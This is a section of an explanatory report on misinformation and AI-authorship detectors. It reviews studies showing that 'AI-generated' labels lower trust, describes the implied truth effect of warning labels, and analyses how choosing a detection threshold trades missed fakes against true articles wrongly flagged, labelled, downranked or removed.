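Labelling a story as AI-generated can make readers believe it less, even though the label only describes how it was written. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested this in two experiments with 4,976 people. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 9.3 points for the label "false". The AI label had a similar effect on true and false headlines, so it did not help people tell them apart.

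The researchers also put the label on human-written headlines, as a detector with false positives would. Perceived accuracy fell by 2.1 points and willingness to share by 3.6 points. The effect is small for one headline, but a reporter whose work was repeatedly mislabelled would lose a little credibility each time. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions of the headlines as more accurate than the human ones, so the drop came from the label, not the writing.

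Full articles produce a similar result. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, styled as a BBC News page. Half of them saw a note at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated it. These readers rated its accuracy 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale and were less interested in learning about the policy. Their support for the policy and their general concern about misinformation did not change significantly.

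The penalty gives publishers a reason not to disclose that they use AI, which may help explain why Russell and colleagues found so few disclosures in American newspapers. A clearer label could reduce the penalty. Altay and Gilardi found that people who saw the words "AI-generated" without an explanation assumed that AI had written the whole article. The label had no significant effect when the researchers explained that a journalist had written the article and AI had only improved its style, or that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. But a detector can't supply such an explanation, because it has no record of how the newsroom used AI.

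### How warnings help the fakes that get through

A missed fake misleads the people who read it. If the platform puts warnings on other stories, the missed fake may also become more believable, because readers assume that it has passed a check. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed that this can be a reasonable inference. In a simplified version of their model, a reader gives a headline a probability t of being true and thinks that a share c of false headlines get warnings, while true ones never do. If the headline has no warning, the probability that it is true becomes

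t / (t + (1 − t)(1 − c))

If a reader initially thinks a headline is 50% likely to be true and believes that warnings cover three-quarters of false headlines, the absence of a warning raises that probability to 80%. If the reader believes that warnings cover only a tenth, it rises to about 53%. The danger is greatest when readers believe that a detector catches far more than it does.

Pennycook and colleagues first tested the effect on 5,271 Americans, who rated 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, six of the false headlines carried a warning that Facebook had used, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". The warning lowered the average accuracy rating of these headlines from 0.220 to 0.187 on a 0-to-1 scale, while the rating of false headlines without warnings rose to 0.229. Both effects were small, perhaps because many people overlooked the discreet warning.

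A second experiment asked 1,568 people who share political content online which headlines they would consider sharing. Of the 16 false headlines, 12 carried a large red "FALSE" stamp.

| Headline | Would share, with no stamps on any headline | Would share, with stamps on some false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | 29.8% | 16.1% |
| False, not stamped | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True, not stamped | 40.9% | 44.5% |

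The stamps still reduced sharing overall in this experiment, with average willingness to share the false headlines falling from 29.8% to about 21%. If both effects stayed the same size, stamps would reduce the sharing of false headlines only if they covered more than about 32% of those headlines. In the MANYFAKE tests, GPT-4o caught fewer than 2% of articles that slightly misrepresented a true claim. Readers who knew that a detector missed so much would presumably infer less from a missing stamp, but few readers know how much a detector misses.

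The effect disappeared, and even reversed slightly, when Pennycook and colleagues also stamped "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true headlines, because an unstamped headline then had to be one that nobody had checked. This remedy suits human fact-checkers better than a detector that screens every article, since the detector leaves no article unchecked. Stamping "TRUE" on every article it didn't flag would endorse the fakes it missed, and could make them more credible than leaving them unstamped.

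Later evidence is mixed. Altay and Gilardi found that AI labels and "false" labels had no significant effect on unlabelled headlines. But their "false" labels covered every false headline, so the experiment could not test whether missed fakes gain credibility. It also had only about 400 people in each group, too few to reliably detect an effect as small as the one in the 2020 accuracy experiment.

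Undetected machine-written articles can also harm the publisher that runs them. The Authors Guild warned that readers may lose trust in writers and the industry when reputable publishers unknowingly release AI-generated work. For a newspaper, the more direct risk is printing an invented quotation or statistic. Detection can also help expose more serious deception, as the audit of American newspapers did with the *Argonaut* and its apparently invented reporters.

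### Different thresholds for different remedies

An operator can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. The table shows three thresholds for a hypothetical veracity detector that screens 100,000 articles, 1,000 of them false.

| Threshold for a flag | False articles caught | False articles missed | True articles flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 950 | 50 | 9,900 | 9% |
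| Medium | 800 | 200 | 1,980 | 29% |
| High | 500 | 500 | 99 | 83% |

Moving from medium to high would spare 1,881 true articles and miss 300 more false ones. The operator therefore has to decide whether missing one fake does more harm than wrongly flagging about six true articles. The answer depends on what happens to a flagged article. Write a for the harm that a remedy does to a true article and b for the harm it prevents when the article is false. The remedy does more good than harm, on average, if the probability that the article is false exceeds

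a / (a + b)

The ratios in the next table are invented, but they show how the remedy changes the threshold.

| Remedy | Effect on a true article | Ratio of a to b | Minimum probability that the article is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral to a human | Uses a reviewer's time | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Warning label | Fewer readers believe it | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Downranking | Fewer readers see it | 9 to 1 | 90% |
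| Removal | Nobody can read it on the platform | 99 to 1 | 99% |

It is debatable whether labelling or downranking harms a publisher more. A label damages the publisher's reputation, but the publisher can see it and object. Downranking may look like an ordinary loss of reader interest. If a platform downranks articles without telling the publishers, it will hear about few of its mistakes.

A false story about a cancer cure can do more harm than one about a celebrity engagement, which raises b and justifies acting on weaker evidence. Cameron Martel, who studies warning labels at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes a similar distinction in *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024). He thinks platforms need options such as downranking and removal for content that could be more harmful. However, hiding a true warning about a medicine also does a lot of harm, so serious subjects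 don't always call for a lower threshold.

Referral has the lowest threshold but is limited by staff time. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each article, the low threshold in the example would require about 1,800 hours and the medium one about 460. At the low threshold, reviewers would spend nine extra hours for every additional fake they caught. They might also trust the flag too much, as the readers in Horne and Nevo's experiments did. Mixing some unflagged articles into the queue, without telling reviewers which ones were flagged, would show whether the flags sway their judgement.

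Operators also need to check what a detector's score means before they use these thresholds. DeBERTa gave a true post about the World Health Organization a 0.999 probability of being fake, which would have put it above even the removal threshold. A sample of recent, hand-checked articles from the same platform can show how often articles with a given score are false. For a removal threshold of 99%, that sample has to be large, because a handful of errors among a few hundred articles is enough to bring the measured share of false articles below 99%.

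An editor who screens for machine authorship may reasonably ask a contributor for notes after a single flag, since this takes an honest writer little time. Refusing payment or publicly accusing the writer requires much stronger evidence, such as invented sources or the writer's own account of how they produced the article.

### Whether screening is worth its errors

The main argument for automated screening is that human checkers can't keep up. Screening nothing would avoid false positives but let every fake through. Supporters can also cite *Online misinformation warning labels work despite distrust of fact-checkers* (2024), which found across 21 experiments that warning labels reduced belief in false posts and willingness to share them, even among people who strongly distrusted fact-checkers. A labelled article stays available, so readers can still judge it for themselves, and the platform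 can remove the label if it was wrong.

But those experiments tested labels on posts that were false. They show how much a correct warning can help, but labels from a detector with many false positives would have the same effect on true stories. Opponents also worry about who bears the errors. A human editor's bad decision usually affects one outlet, while several platforms that use the same detector could all suppress the same accurate article. The errors can also repeatedly affect the same groups, such as second-language writers or entertainment reporters.

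Automated verdicts most endanger legitimate speech when a true story contradicts what most sources say. The *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, reported the politician John Edwards's extramarital affair, which the mainstream press initially declined to pursue. A detector that judged style or the publisher's reputation would have had reason to reject the story, and one that searched for corroboration might have found none. Fact-checkers and editors can also make this mistake, but an editor can phone the reporter and ask to see the evidence.

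Screening is therefore easiest to justify when a flag leads to a human check, or to a label that shows readers the evidence behind it. Automatic removal is much harder to justify, because when fakes are rare, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can be wrong about half of the articles it removes. Removing copies of a claim that fact-checkers have already rejected is easier to defend, because the software only has to recognise the claim.
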